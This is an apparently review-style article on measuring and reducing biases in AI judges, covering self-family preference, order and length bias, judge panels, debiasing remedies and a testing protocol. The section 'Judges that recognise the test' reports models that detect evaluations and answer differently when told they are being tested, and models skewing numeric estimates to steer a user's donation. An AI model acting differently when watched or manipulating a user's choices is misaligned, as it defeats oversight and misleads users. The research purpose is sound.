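Choosing a judge that wrote neither answer avoids self-preference, but the judge may still favour related models. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) tested four families of open models (Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi). No judge saw its own answers, yet each family's answers received 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points more support from the judge of that family than from the other three judges. Familiarity may partly explain this, since text from a judge's own family was about twice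 as predictable to it per token.

To measure this, Awuni and colleagues compared how different judges treated the same answers. Comparing how one judge treats different families would have been misleading. By that measure, the Qwen judge favoured its own family by 16 points and the Yi judge showed no bias, mainly because Qwen wrote the best answers and Yi the worst. With the answers held constant, both judges favoured their own family by 7.6 points.

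### Fixing the criteria in advance

Writing the criteria before judging makes it harder for a judge to treat the same fact as a strength in one candidate and a weakness in another. A fully mechanical criterion, such as whether a program passes its tests, removes any bias from a cue that doesn't affect the result. In the human studies, rules like these reduced favouritism, but general warnings did not.

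Most criteria for model judges leave them more discretion. Soumik had five judges score each answer from 1 to 5 on accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning before choosing a winner. This changed agreement with human preferences on MT-Bench by −1.0 to +2.2 points, and no change was statistically significant. The judges did not have to base their choice on their scores, and formatting can still influence the result through a criterion such as clarity. A stricter test would have a program calculate the winner from the scores.

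### Asking in both orders

Order bias is the easiest to cancel after the fact. Suppose a judge's preference for answer A over answer B is q, and being first adds b to either answer. The judge's preference for A is then

q + b when A comes first, and q − b when B comes first

The average is q, so the order bias disappears exactly, provided that it is the same size both ways.

Many judges report only a winner, so users commonly record a tie when the two orders give different winners. A judge that always picks the first answer then produces only ties. But the rule also discards real preferences. If q is 0.3 and b is 0.5, the judge prefers A by 0.8 in one order and B by 0.2 in the other. The rule records a tie, while averaging the two margins would correctly make A the winner.

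In Soumik's study, the rule raised agreement on MT-Bench by 0.7 to 4.7 points. Human raters had called about a quarter of those comparisons ties, so extra ties were often right. On LLMBar, where one answer is clearly better but the other has superficial appeal, the rule lowered accuracy for all five judges, by 1.5 to 11.1 points. Where a tie is never the right answer, sending disputed cases to another judge or a person would make more sense.

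Whether swapping is necessary depends on the judge. Soumik found an order bias of at most 0.04 with identical answers, but the judges tested by Awuni and colleagues reversed their verdict in 55.4% of pairs when the order changed. Random indecision can't explain that rate, because a judge that picks answer A with probability p each time, regardless of order, contradicts itself with probability 2p(1 − p), which is never more than 50%. The two results are compatible, since Awuni and colleagues used older open models in compressed form and compared answers that differed in content.

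Swapping the order of the answers doesn't remove cues within the answers themselves, such as length or formatting, because a padded answer is equally long in either position. In Soumik's tests, swapping changed formatting bias by no more than 0.06.

### Correcting for length

Users can't blind a judge to length, because cutting an answer changes what it says. They can instead estimate how much length affects the verdicts and subtract that effect. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, did this for a benchmark in which a GPT-4 judge compares each model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model. They fitted the formula

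log odds of a win = model + φ × tanh(d) + instruction

The first term represents the model's general quality relative to the baseline, and the last accounts for how hard each instruction is. The difference in length, d, is measured in standard deviations, and φ measures how much length matters. Because tanh levels off, each extra paragraph counts for less. Setting d to zero estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's.

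Suppose a model is exactly as good as the baseline but always writes answers one standard deviation longer, and φ is 1. Since tanh(1) is 0.76, the model wins 68% of the time before the correction and 50% after it.

When Dubois and colleagues told the baseline model to be concise or detailed, its win rate against its ordinary answers ranged from 22.9% to 64.3%. The correction narrowed this range to between 41.9% and 51.6%. It also raised the correlation between the benchmark's rankings and those of Chatbot Arena, where people vote, from 0.94 to 0.98. The benefit was less clear for some other models. The win rate of a GPT-4 version from June 2023 varied by 13.8 points before the correction and 12.2 after, although its win rates were higher overall.

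Some of the remaining differences may be deserved, because a detailed answer can be better, but developers can still exploit them. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) reports that one model's corrected win rate varied between 23% and 29% when the requested length was changed.

*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the method also needs both long and short answers from every model. In the invented example above, the model always wrote longer answers, so no one could tell from the data whether it won because of quality or length. The correction also applies to a model's overall win rate, so an applicant can't use it to find out whether length decided their case.

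### What averaging can and cannot cancel

Suppose judge i on a panel gives an answer the score

sᵢ = q + bᵢ + eᵢ

where q is the answer's true quality, bᵢ is the judge's bias and eᵢ is a random error that averages zero. The panel's average score is q plus the average bias plus the average error. If all n judges have the same bias b, the panel's bias is also b, however many judges there are.

The errors do shrink. If each has variance σ² and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their sum is nσ² + n(n − 1)ρσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

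variance = σ²[1 + (n − 1)ρ] / n

If five judges each have a bias of +0.4, an error standard deviation of σ = 1 and a correlation of ρ = 0.6 between their errors, averaging their scores reduces the variance from 1 to (1 + 4 × 0.6)/5, or 0.68, but leaves the bias at +0.4. If their errors were independent, the variance would fall to 0.2. With ρ = 0.6, adding more judges can't bring the variance below 0.6, because the correlated part of the errors doesn't average out.

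The panel's bias shrinks only if the judges' biases differ. If two of the five had a bias of −0.4 and the other three +0.4, the average would be +0.08. Real judges differ more on some cues than on others. Averaging the verdicts of Soumik's five judges would give a length bias of +0.18, because two of them slightly preferred shorter answers. The formatting bias would be +0.53, because all five preferred formatted answers. GPT-4o scored −0.04 on length and +0.10 on formatting, so it was less biased on both cues than the panel would have been.

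A majority vote can strengthen a shared bias. If five judges each have an independent 70% chance of choosing a formatted answer over an equally good unformatted one, the majority will choose the formatted answer 84% of the time.

### How similar the judges are

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) measured how much independent information a real panel provides. The nine judges came from seven companies and included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. Three of the four tests used questions about short texts that 100 people had labelled, and the fourth, RewardBench, asked which of two answers was better.

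If n judges make errors with an average correlation of ρ, their number of effective votes is n/[1 + (n − 1)ρ]. This is the number of independent judges whose average would have the same variance. On the first test, the average correlation was 0.39, so nine judges gave 2.2 effective votes.

| Task | Effective votes | Panel accuracy | Best single judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether one sentence follows from another (MNLI) | 2.2 | 72.0% | 71.8% |
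| The same task with other sentences (SNLI) | 2.4 | 77.7% | 84.2% |
| Which of two hypotheses fits better (AlphaNLI) | 2.5 | 88.7% | 91.2% |
| Which of two answers is better (RewardBench) | 2.0 | 92.7% | 95.5% |

Even unanimous verdicts on the first test were wrong 9.1% of the time. Independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all make the same mistake. Differences in how hard the questions were for everyone explained only a small part of the panel's shortfall on that test. Step-by-step reasoning raised the correlation between the judges' errors to 0.46.

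Using judges from different companies on a panel helped little. Pairs of judges from the same company had only slightly more similar errors than other pairs, and the pair with the most similar errors was Claude and Gemini, at 0.60.

A panel may still be a reasonable choice for someone who can't tell which judge is best, since finding out requires questions with known answers. Kohli notes that earlier work favouring panels compared them with the average judge, which is easier to beat than the best one.

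Models also make similar errors on other tasks. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), a majority vote of fifteen models was right on 84.3% of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5%. For 98.4% of questions, at least one model was right. The models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, compared with 0.1 to 0.3 among people. By Kohli's formula, those three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters.

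Better models may make this worse. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models and found that the more accurate ones made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. In a simulation, 20 employers each used a randomly chosen model to pick the top quarter of applicants for interviews. About 20% of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with 0.3% if each employer had chosen at random. These exclusions may not all have been mistakes, since some applicants could have been poor candidates for every employer.

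These correlations cover errors of every kind, but a user worried about one cue needs to know whether it biases the judges in the same direction. The 18 models in *Small Changes, Big Impact* showed moderate to strong agreement about which ethnic and gender groups to rank highest, so using a panel of them for hiring would keep much of that bias. A mixed panel should be more effective against preference for related models, because each judge favours a different family. With one judge from each of the four families, a judge's preference would raise its own family's average score by only a quarter of the preference's size, and the other families would get a similar boost. The choice of judges still matters, as Awuni and colleagues found that panels with a different mix produced a different outcome from the balanced panel in 18.5% of comparisons.

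### Separating shared bias from quality

If judges share a bias, it may leave a pattern in their scores that a better method than averaging could detect. Zhao, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *CARE*, model each score in roughly this way:

score = a × quality + c × shared bias + error

where a and c differ between judges. Their method looks at which judges' scores rise and fall together across many answers. It separates links between particular judges from factors that affect many of them, and takes the factor with the strongest shared effect to be quality. It then weights the judges by how closely they follow that factor, without needing any correct answers.

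On six sets of scored answers, the method reduced error by an average of 17% compared with simple averaging. Zhao and colleagues also tested it on answers to which other researchers had added fake citations. The citations changed the panel's average score by 0.33 points, compared with 0.23 under the new method. For added emojis and formatting, the change fell from 0.51 to 0.38 points, so roughly 70% to 75% of the bias remained across the two tests.

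The method's main weakness is that it assumes quality has the strongest shared effect on the judges' scores. If formatting affected the scores more than quality did, the method would treat formatting as quality and give the most weight to the judges most influenced by it. Zhao and colleagues suggest checking against a small set of human ratings when this is a risk. Kohli doubts that any such method can recover much independent information from similar judges, but did not test this one. Zhao and colleagues also used different judges from Kohli's, all small models with at most 14 billion parameters.

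### Letting judges debate

Judges on a panel can also discuss a case before deciding. In *Judging with Many Minds*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had one model give a verdict and another criticise it, for three rounds. They measured how often the final verdict stayed the same when they swapped the order of the answers, lengthened one, added a claim about majority opinion or asked the judge to reason first.

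Debate made the verdicts less consistent for every kind of change. When DeepSeek-V3 debated a copy of itself, the share of verdicts unchanged by a swap fell from 82% to 72% after one round, and later rounds did not restore it. Ma and colleagues conclude that debate amplifies bias. However, they had encouraged the critic to disagree with the judge, which could make verdicts less stable whether or not a cue was present. Running the same debate twice with no change to the input would show how much of the drop was just instability.

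The quality of the critic also mattered. After three rounds with a critic modified to have no order bias, GPT-4o-mini kept 83% of its verdicts, compared with 65% when it debated itself and 79% without debate.

Ma and colleagues also tested a less confrontational procedure, in which one model reads several independent verdicts and picks one or writes its own. The procedure's consistency was usually within about 2% of a single judge's, so it avoided the harm of debate but brought little overall improvement.

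### More agreement without less bias

Soumik compared nine procedures, including the criteria and order swap described above, step-by-step reasoning and panels. Combining criteria, reasoning and both orders produced the largest gain on MT-Bench, raising Claude Sonnet 4's agreement with human preferences by 11.5 points. The table shows what happened to two of the biases. A positive score means a preference for formatted or longer answers.

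| Judge | Procedure | Agreement with people | Formatting bias | Length bias |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Basic prompt | 58.0% | +0.68 | −0.12 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Reasoning | 65.2% | +0.49 | +0.06 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Combination | 69.5% | +0.73 | +0.14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Basic prompt | 66.0% | +0.76 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Reasoning | 66.2% | +0.60 | +0.40 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Combination | 65.5% | +0.74 | +0.32 |
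| Llama 3.3-70B | Basic prompt | 65.0% | +0.40 | +0.44 |
| Llama 3.3-70B | Combination | 69.5% | +0.35 | +0.56 |

With the combination, Claude's formatting bias rose from 0.68 to 0.73, but this small increase could be chance because it comes from 100 pairs. Its slight preference for shorter answers became a slight preference for longer ones. GPT-4o's length bias shifted more, from −0.04 to +0.28, while its agreement with people barely changed.

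Agreement and bias can diverge because they are measured on different pairs. Soumik measured formatting bias on pairs that differed only in layout. In most MT-Bench pairs the content differs too, so a judge that reads the content more carefully will agree with people more often, even if it still favours headings when the content is equal.

For Claude, the combination had the highest agreement, but reasoning by itself left less formatting bias. None of the nine procedures removed the formatting before judging. Removing it would have reduced the bias on Soumik's formatting pairs to zero for every judge, as long as the two versions then had the same text.

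## How to test whether the bias changed

Under Soumik's combined procedure, Claude Sonnet 4 agreed with people more often but still preferred formatted answers. Anyone who measured only agreement would have thought the judge had become fairer. Each of the nine steps below prevents a different mistake of this kind. The protocol works for any remedy, although step 8 requires access to the judge's activations.

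| Step | Wrong conclusion it prevents |
|---|---|
| 1. Put the cue on good and bad answers alike | A judge that distrusts the cue is fair |
| 2. Include preferences that the judge should keep | A judge that no longer notices quality is fair |
| 3. Compare the remedy with a placebo | The remedy's content helped, when any change would have |
| 4. Test cues, contexts and biases that played no part in developing the remedy | Success on familiar examples will carry over |
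| 5. Make the test look like ordinary work | A judge that does well in an obvious test will do well in use |
| 6. Set the largest acceptable gap and the sample size in advance | No significant gap means no gap |
| 7. Separate errors from favouritism | Favouritism fell, when only accuracy rose |
| 8. Intervene on the supposed cause | A change inside the judge caused the improvement because both happened together |
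| 9. Repeat the test in long conversations and after further training | A remedy that works once will keep working |

### Pairs that expose overcorrection

Several of the studies described so far put the cue only on the wrong answer, so a judge that rejected every answer with the cue would have scored perfectly. To catch this, a tester needs three versions of each pair of answers: one without the cue, one with the cue on the worse answer and one with the cue on the better answer. The table shows how often three invented judges would choose the better answer.

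| Judge | No cue | Cue on the worse answer | Cue on the better answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Favours the cue | 80% | 66% | 92% |
| Ignores the cue | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Distrusts the cue | 80% | 92% | 66% |

Subtracting the third column from the fourth shows the direction and size of the bias. The difference is +26 points for the judge that favours the cue, 0 for the judge that ignores it and −26 for the judge that distrusts it. A good remedy moves this difference toward zero, and overcorrection moves it past zero. A test with the cue only on the worse answer would mislead, because it would rank the distrustful judge first. Averaging the two columns would also mislead, because both biased judges get 79%, barely below the fair one.

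The tester should look for bias in both directions from the start, because the direction can differ between older and newer models, as it did in the hiring audit by Gao and colleagues.

The test also needs pairs in which a feature related to the cue does matter. Soumik's test set, for instance, has 50 pairs in which one answer is padded and 25 in which one answer is cut short. A remedy for length bias should reduce the judge's preference for padding without reducing its preference for complete answers. If both fall, the judge may have become less sensitive to everything that comes with length. The steering vectors in *Breaking the Mirror* had a similar problem, since they overturned deserved as well as undeserved self-preference.

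Pairs help only if both versions stay in the analysis. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, tested five models on job applications, loan applications and emergency medical cases that differed only in the person's name. When they reworded the instructions for a subset of the job applications, the raw figures seemed to show a shift of 0.32 points against Black applicants, but the Black and White names in that subset were on different applications. When they compared names on the same applications, the shift was 0.01. If a judge refuses to assess one version of a pair or gives an invalid answer, the tester should drop the other version too and report how often this happened.

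### A placebo for each remedy

Adding text to a prompt can change a judge's bias whatever the text is about. *Conditional Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2026) found that a neutral extra message from the user increased measured bias in seven of eight models and reduced it in Claude 3.5 Haiku. For Llama-3.1-8B, the increase was about a quarter of the original bias.

Comparing a bias warning with no warning mixes the effect of its content with the effect of having more text. A placebo instruction separates the two. It should have the same length and position as the warning but be about something unrelated, such as how to write the date. Suppose the gap between two groups is 8 points with no added text, 6 with the placebo and 5 with the warning. The warning's content then accounts for only 1 point of the 3-point reduction.

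Other remedies need different placebos:

| Remedy | Placebo |
|---|---|
| Bias warning | An unrelated instruction of equal length |
| Self-review | A second look at the verdict with no mention of bias |
| Fine-tuning | The same amount of training on similar examples without the correction |
| Activation steering | An edit of the same size in a random direction |
| Blinding | Deletion of an equally long detail unrelated to the cue |
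| Panel | The same number of verdicts from one judge |

Fine-tuning a control model on ordinary text is expensive, but results can be misleading without one. *Textual Data Bias Detection and Mitigation* (2025) compared models trained on debiased text with models trained on ordinary text. A substantial part of the apparent improvement may have come from the training itself rather than from the debiased text.

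### Cues, contexts and biases that are new

A developer who wrote a warning while looking at fabricated citations should test it on other kinds of false authority, such as an invented job title. Setting aside a random tenth of the citation examples is not enough, because those examples resemble the rest. Roy and colleagues set a good example with people by retesting interventions designed for attractiveness on political affiliation.

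The context matters as much as the cue. In Karvonen and Marks's audit, the fairness instructions seemed to work until the prompt included details about a real employer. *AgentFairBench* (2026) cites this as a warning about tests with too little context. *Contextual StereoSet* (2026) varied the place, year, writing style and supposed observer in questions about stereotypes. Changing the year had a consistent effect across 13 models, while the effects of style and observer depended on the model.

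A tester should also vary whether the input states the cue or only implies it. *ImplicitBBQ* (2026) replaced direct statements of identity with characteristics that people associate with a group. Models that seemed unbiased when a question named the group still stereotyped when the question only implied it. Worked examples in the prompt helped more than the other prompting methods, but models still stereotyped more when the group was implied than when it was named.

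A remedy for one bias can make another worse. In *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026) trained three small models to reduce gender bias, then tested them for bias on nine attributes. They used the BBQ questions, half of which give too little information to identify the right person.

When the researchers combined both kinds of question, accuracy improved for most attributes. But on questions with too little information, all three models became significantly less accurate about physical appearance, and accuracy also fell for sexual orientation and disability. A model that began naming a person more often would show this pattern, because it would gain accuracy on the questions that have an answer and lose it on the others. *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?* (2025) tested four other remedies on ten models and also found that they often affected biases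 they did not target.

After applying a remedy for length bias, the tester should measure formatting, authority and the other main cues again. Testing many cues makes false alarms more likely. With 36 separate tests at the usual 5% level, one would expect about two false alarms even if nothing had changed. To allow for this, Vohra and Ravikiran fixed their list of 36 planned comparisons in advance and used a stricter threshold.

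### Judges that recognise the test

A model might avoid bias only when a prompt looks like a test. An early sign of this came from *Large Language Models Show Human-like Social Desirability Biases in Survey Responses* (2024), in which GPT-4 described itself more flatteringly when a prompt contained more items from a personality test. Telling models that they were being evaluated had a similar effect. Okada and Furukawa (2026), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Socially Desirable Responding in LLMs*, reduced flattering answers in nine models by making them choose between equally desirable statements.

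Newer models can often tell tests from ordinary use. The twelve models in *EvalDetectBench* (2026) distinguished test transcripts from ordinary ones with an AUC above 0.75, where 0.5 is guessing. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that, for all six models examined, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones using the model's activations. But a model can recognise a test without changing its answers.

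*Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) provides more direct evidence of a change. The researchers asked models to estimate quantities such as the number of spots on all living giraffes, and told them that the user would donate to a good or a bad cause depending on whether the estimate exceeded a threshold. Most models skewed their estimates to favor a donation to the good cause. When the researchers added a sentence saying that the prompt was part of an evaluation, the bias almost disappeared in Claude Opus 4.7 and reversed in Gemini 3.1 Pro. These models had probably not treated the original prompt as a test, because if they had, the added sentence would have made little difference.

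A fairness instruction might also work partly by making the prompt look like a test. In another experiment by Betley and colleagues, coding agents graded answers labeled with different models' names, although one model had written them all. Every agent gave higher scores to answers labeled with the name of a more capable model. An instruction to rate fairly removed this bias in Claude Code but not in Codex. Even if the instruction helped by hinting at a test, it would still help in ordinary use as long as it stayed in the prompt. A hint that appears only in the test is riskier, because it could make the judge look less biased than it is in ordinary use.

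Gao and Kreiss (2025), in *Measuring Bias or Measuring the Task*, varied how much prompts looked like tests of gender bias. Prompts that looked more like tests made six open models more likely to use "they" and less likely to use "he". However, some of those prompts asked for a "gendered pronoun", which changes the task as well as hinting at its purpose.

Side-by-side comparisons are also hard to interpret. In *FairFund-Bench* (Lukk, 2026), fourteen models divided $10,000 among people who needed financial help. In the transparent version, the appeals were identical except for the names. The models usually split the money equally, and the racial gap was $36. In the disguised version, the appeals also described different situations, and the gap was $121. Each racial group appeared equally often with each situation, so Lukk could still estimate the effect of race across many prompts.

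Models may split money equally between identical appeals because the appeals are identical, rather than because they notice a test and hide their bias. Vohra and Ravikiran's models ranked otherwise identical candidates as tied every time, whether the candidates differed in race or only in a hobby or neighbourhood. In disguised tests of hiring, lending and medical triage, Vohra and Ravikiran found no demographic gap that remained significant after they allowed for the number of comparisons.

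They also found that it is easy to overestimate how often models recognize a fairness test. In a separate conversation, they showed each model its earlier prompt and asked what the prompt was for. When the models chose from a list, they called 70% of the disguised prompts fairness tests, but they also chose that option for 74% of prompts with no demographic difference. When they answered in their own words, they identified 89% of the transparent prompts as tests of fairness or bias, but only 2% of the disguised ones. The open-ended question is the better check because it doesn't suggest an answer.

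A test is easiest to disguise when the judge assesses one item at a time, because the tester can run the two versions of a pair in separate conversations, mixed in with ordinary work. It also helps to repeat the test with an added sentence announcing an evaluation. If the verdicts change, a good result in an obvious test is weak evidence of how the judge behaves in ordinary use. If they stay the same, either recognising the test doesn't affect the verdicts or the judge had already recognised it without the announcement.

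### How small a gap the test can rule out

With 100 applicants per group and an acceptance rate near 50%, the 95% confidence interval for the gap between two groups extends about 14 percentage points in each direction. A test of that size could easily miss a gap of 10 points, so a non-significant result would not show that the judge was fair.

For two separate groups of n applicants with acceptance rate p, the interval extends by

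w = 1.96 × √(2p(1 − p) / n)

With p = 0.5, an interval of ±2 points requires about 4,800 applicants per group. Counterfactual pairs can reduce this number, because most pairs get the same verdict twice and add little random variation. If the gap is small, the required number of pairs is approximately

n = D × (1.96 / w)²

where D is the share of pairs with different verdicts. In the hiring study by Gao and colleagues, D was 5.8% for GPT-3.5-turbo and about 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. An interval of ±2 points would therefore take about 560 pairs for the first model and 1,440 for the second.

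Both formulas assume independent cases. Putting 400 names on each of 12 résumés produces 4,800 verdicts but only 12 independent sets of qualifications. *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026) reports 8,387 measurements made with 63 test items and estimates that they contain about as much information as 870 independent measurements.

Equivalence testing checks whether the gap is small enough to accept, which a non-significant result doesn't show, even with a large sample. The tester chooses a margin in advance, say 2 points, and accepts the judge only if the whole 90% confidence interval for the gap lies between −2 and +2. This is the same as running two tests at the 5% level, one to rule out a gap of +2 or more and the other to rule out −2 or less.

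| Gap (90% interval) | Conclusion with a 2-point margin |
|---|---|
| 0.5 (−5.0 to 6.0) | Undecided, since a large gap is still possible |
| 0.5 (−0.8 to 1.8) | Close enough to equal |
| 1.2 (0.6 to 1.8) | A real gap, but smaller than the margin |
| 4.0 (2.5 to 5.5) | A real gap, larger than the margin |

Showing equivalence takes more data than the earlier formulas suggest. If the true gap is zero and acceptance is near 50%, the tester needs about 10,700 applicants in each of two separate groups for an 80% chance of showing equivalence within 2 percentage points. With paired applicants, the tester needs about 2,100 pairs if 10% of pairs get different verdicts.

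Vohra and Ravikiran used this method to check for a racial penalty when models ranked four candidates. Their margin was 0.067 rank positions, the largest racial gap Lukk had reported for rankings. In hiring, they estimated a gap of 0.008 positions, with a 90% interval from about −0.04 to 0.05, so they could rule out a gap as large as the margin. In lending and triage, they could rule out only gaps larger than 0.132 and 0.232 positions, so a gap of 0.067 remained possible. They also added artificial gaps to the triage data to check whether their analysis would detect them. They estimated an added gap of 0.50 as 0.48, but could not reliably distinguish added gaps of 0.05 and 0.10 from zero.

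No formula can determine what margin is acceptable. If 100,000 people from one group apply, a gap of 2 percentage points means about 2,000 fewer acceptances. Gaps in opposite directions can also cancel out, so the tester should report D alongside the share of verdicts that change when the judge evaluates the same text twice.

To show that a remedy changed the bias, the tester has to compare the gap before the remedy with the gap after it. Suppose the gap is 4 points before (95% interval 1 to 7) and 2.5 points after (95% interval −0.5 to 5.5). Only the first gap is statistically significant, but the 1.5-point difference between them could easily be chance. With separate groups, an interval of ±2 points around the change requires about 9,600 applicants in each of the four groups. Using the same cases throughout also helps. Soumik had every procedure judge the same 400 comparisons, but could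 still reliably detect only changes in agreement of at least about 4 to 5 points.

### Errors and favouritism

If the tester knows the right verdicts, signal detection theory can separate a judge's errors from its favouritism. Axt and Lai (2019), in *Reducing Discrimination*, used it to study people who were selecting applicants. Let H be the share of qualified candidates that the judge accepts, and F the share of unqualified candidates that it accepts. The function z converts a share into a position on the standard normal curve, so z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1. Then

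d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½[z(H) + z(F)]

The tester calculates sensitivity, d′, and the criterion, c, for each group. Sensitivity is higher when the judge is better at telling qualified candidates from unqualified ones. The criterion is the judge's threshold for accepting someone, and it is negative when the threshold is lenient and positive when it is strict.

| Group | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
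| A | 0.80 | 0.40 | 1.09 | −0.29 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.30 | 1.05 | 0 |

This judge is about equally good at recognising qualified candidates in both groups, but it holds group A to a lower standard. If half of each group is qualified, it accepts 60% of group A and 50% of group B.

Now suppose a remedy makes the judge read more carefully, so that d′ rises to 2.2 for both groups while the thresholds stay the same. The gap in acceptance falls from 10 points to about 6. Fewer candidates suffer from the double standard, but it is still there, and the gap would widen again if candidates were harder to tell apart.

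The same improvement in the gap can therefore have different causes. Axt and Lai describe a company that assesses 50 men and 50 women, half of each qualified, and gets 40% of its decisions wrong. Three quarters of the errors about men help them, and three quarters of the errors about women hurt them, so the company hires 35 men and 15 women. If it cuts its errors to 8% without changing who they favour, it hires 27 men and 23 women. It also hires 27 men and 23 women if it still gets 40% wrong but only 55% of the errors about men help them and 55% of those about women hurt them. (The paper's own tables print slightly smaller gaps, but these numbers follow from its description.)

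In eight studies with 7,921 people, Axt and Lai found that giving people more or less time changed how many errors they made but not which group the errors favoured. Asking them to avoid favouring a particular group reduced favouritism but not errors, and removing the demographic information reduced both. If a bias warning affects a model judge as it affects people, the two thresholds should move closer together while d′ stays about the same. A rise in d′ alone would suggest that the judge had become more careful but not more even-handed.

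The method can't be used in audits such as Karvonen and Marks's, where nobody knows which candidates deserved an interview. If H or F is 0 or 1, its z-score is infinite, so testers commonly add half a case to each count. The formulas also assume that the judge's impressions of qualified and unqualified candidates follow normal curves of equal width.

### Finding out how the remedy worked

Suppose a warning reduces a judge's bias and weakens the cue's trace in the judge's activations. The weaker trace may have reduced the bias, or the warning may have caused the two changes separately. This is a question about mediation, and the indirect effect is again a × b, where a is the warning's effect on the activations and b is the activations' effect on the score. If the warning moves the activations by 5 units and each unit changes the score by 0.2 points, the indirect effect is 1.0 point. If the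 bias fell by 1.2 points in total, the other 0.2 points came about another way.

The calculation depends on an accurate estimate of b. Researchers often train a probe, a small classifier that detects the cue from the model's activations, and check whether its output correlates with the bias. But a probe can detect information that the model doesn't use to reach its verdict. The correlation can also arise because a more conspicuous cue changes those activations more and also affects the verdict more through a separate pathway.

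It is better to change the activations and see what happens to the verdict. The tester first records the judge's activations along the cue's direction, both with and without the warning, and then makes three edits:

| Test | Edit | Result that supports the explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Sufficiency | Leave out the warning, but set the activations to their values with it | The bias falls as much as it did with the warning |
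| Necessity | Keep the warning, but set the activations to their values without it | The bias returns |
| Control | Make an edit of the same size in another direction | The bias hardly changes |

Suppose the bias is 1.6 points without the warning and 0.4 with it. In the first test it falls to 0.6, so the change in activations is enough to produce most of the improvement. In the second test it rises only to 1.0, so half of the improvement remains without that change. The warning must therefore also reduce the bias in some way that doesn't involve this direction.

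Xu and colleagues showed that adding bias directions to clean answers is enough to produce the bias. To test whether the judge normally depends on those directions, they suggest path patching, which replaces the signals that pass between particular parts of a model.

A bias direction can have a clear causal effect and still account for little of the problem. In *How Does Alignment Tuning Shape Representations of Sycophancy and Related Cue-Induced Biases* (2026), steering along a bias direction could add or remove bias, but it corrected only 7% to 20% of the errors the cues caused. The researchers limited the steering strength so that at least 90% of correct answers stayed correct.

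Random directions are a fairly easy control to beat because, among thousands of dimensions, most directions have little to do with anything the judge uses. The direction for a different cue, which Xu and colleagues also tried, is a harder control. The tester should also check the preferences from step 2 after each edit, because an edit that removes the bias by making the judge's scores meaningless doesn't show that the direction was necessary for the bias.

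### How long the effect lasts

Most tests give the judge one item in a fresh conversation, but companies sometimes save money by having it judge many items in the same conversation. Temkit had twelve models review code, moderate comments and assess meals, with each item presented either alone or after 5 to 50 earlier verdicts. When most of the earlier verdicts were "no", the models became more likely to say "no", and likewise for "yes". The average shift was about five percentage points, and roughly twice that for items the model was unsure about. Five earlier verdicts had as much effect as fifty.

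In such a system, a candidate's chances can depend on who came before. Temkit recommends either starting a fresh conversation for each item or mixing items likely to get a yes with items likely to get a no.

Instructions and steering can also weaken as a conversation grows, and an average over the whole conversation could hide this decline. *Contrastive Covariance Subspaces for Activation Steering* (2026) measured how often replies from Qwen3-8B both followed a requested theme and remained fluent. Over 20 turns, the share fell from 91% to 71% with an instruction, from 36% to 10% with a standard steering method, and from 93% to 80% with the paper's own steering method. *Model vs. User* (2026) found that models instructed to favour particular values drifted back toward their usual ones, while steered models sometimes got stuck repeating themselves.

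Steering does not always fade. In *VERS* (2026), edits that removed expressions of doubt from a model's reasoning worked as well in the 50th paragraph as in the first, while random edits of the same size had little effect. None of these three studies measured bias in a judge, so we can't predict from them how long a fairness remedy will last. A tester can find out by placing counterfactual pairs at the beginning, middle and end of the longest conversations the judge will have in practice.

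Further training is a greater risk, even when the training data seem harmless. In *Efficiency vs. Alignment*, Taraghi, Pequignot and colleagues (2025) tested 235 versions of four models, each further trained on ordinary conversations. Fairness improved in some versions and worsened in others, depending on the original model and the training method. Methods that added small trainable components inside the model generally did less harm than methods that added trained vectors to the prompt.

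*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) reports a much larger effect. Every training example showed behaviour that was appropriate in its original context, but the models carried it over to contexts where it was not. On questions about gender equality, the share of inappropriate answers rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Inspecting the training examples one by one would not have revealed the problem.

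The order of training can matter too. In *GRADIEND* (2025), GPT-2 lost the benefit of a debiasing method when the researchers fine-tuned it afterwards, but not when they applied the method last. A developer may not have to repeat the whole debiasing process after each fine-tuning. *Mitigating Biases in Language Models via Bias Unlearning* (2025) describes transferring the weight changes that reduced bias in a base model to a fine-tuned version of it.

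Users of commercial models may not know when a model has been trained further because, as Temkit points out, a provider can update a model without changing its name. Recording the exact version, where the provider discloses it, and rerunning a set of pairs at regular intervals would help users notice when a judge's bias has changed. They should also replace some of the pairs each time, because a published test can end up in the next model's training data.
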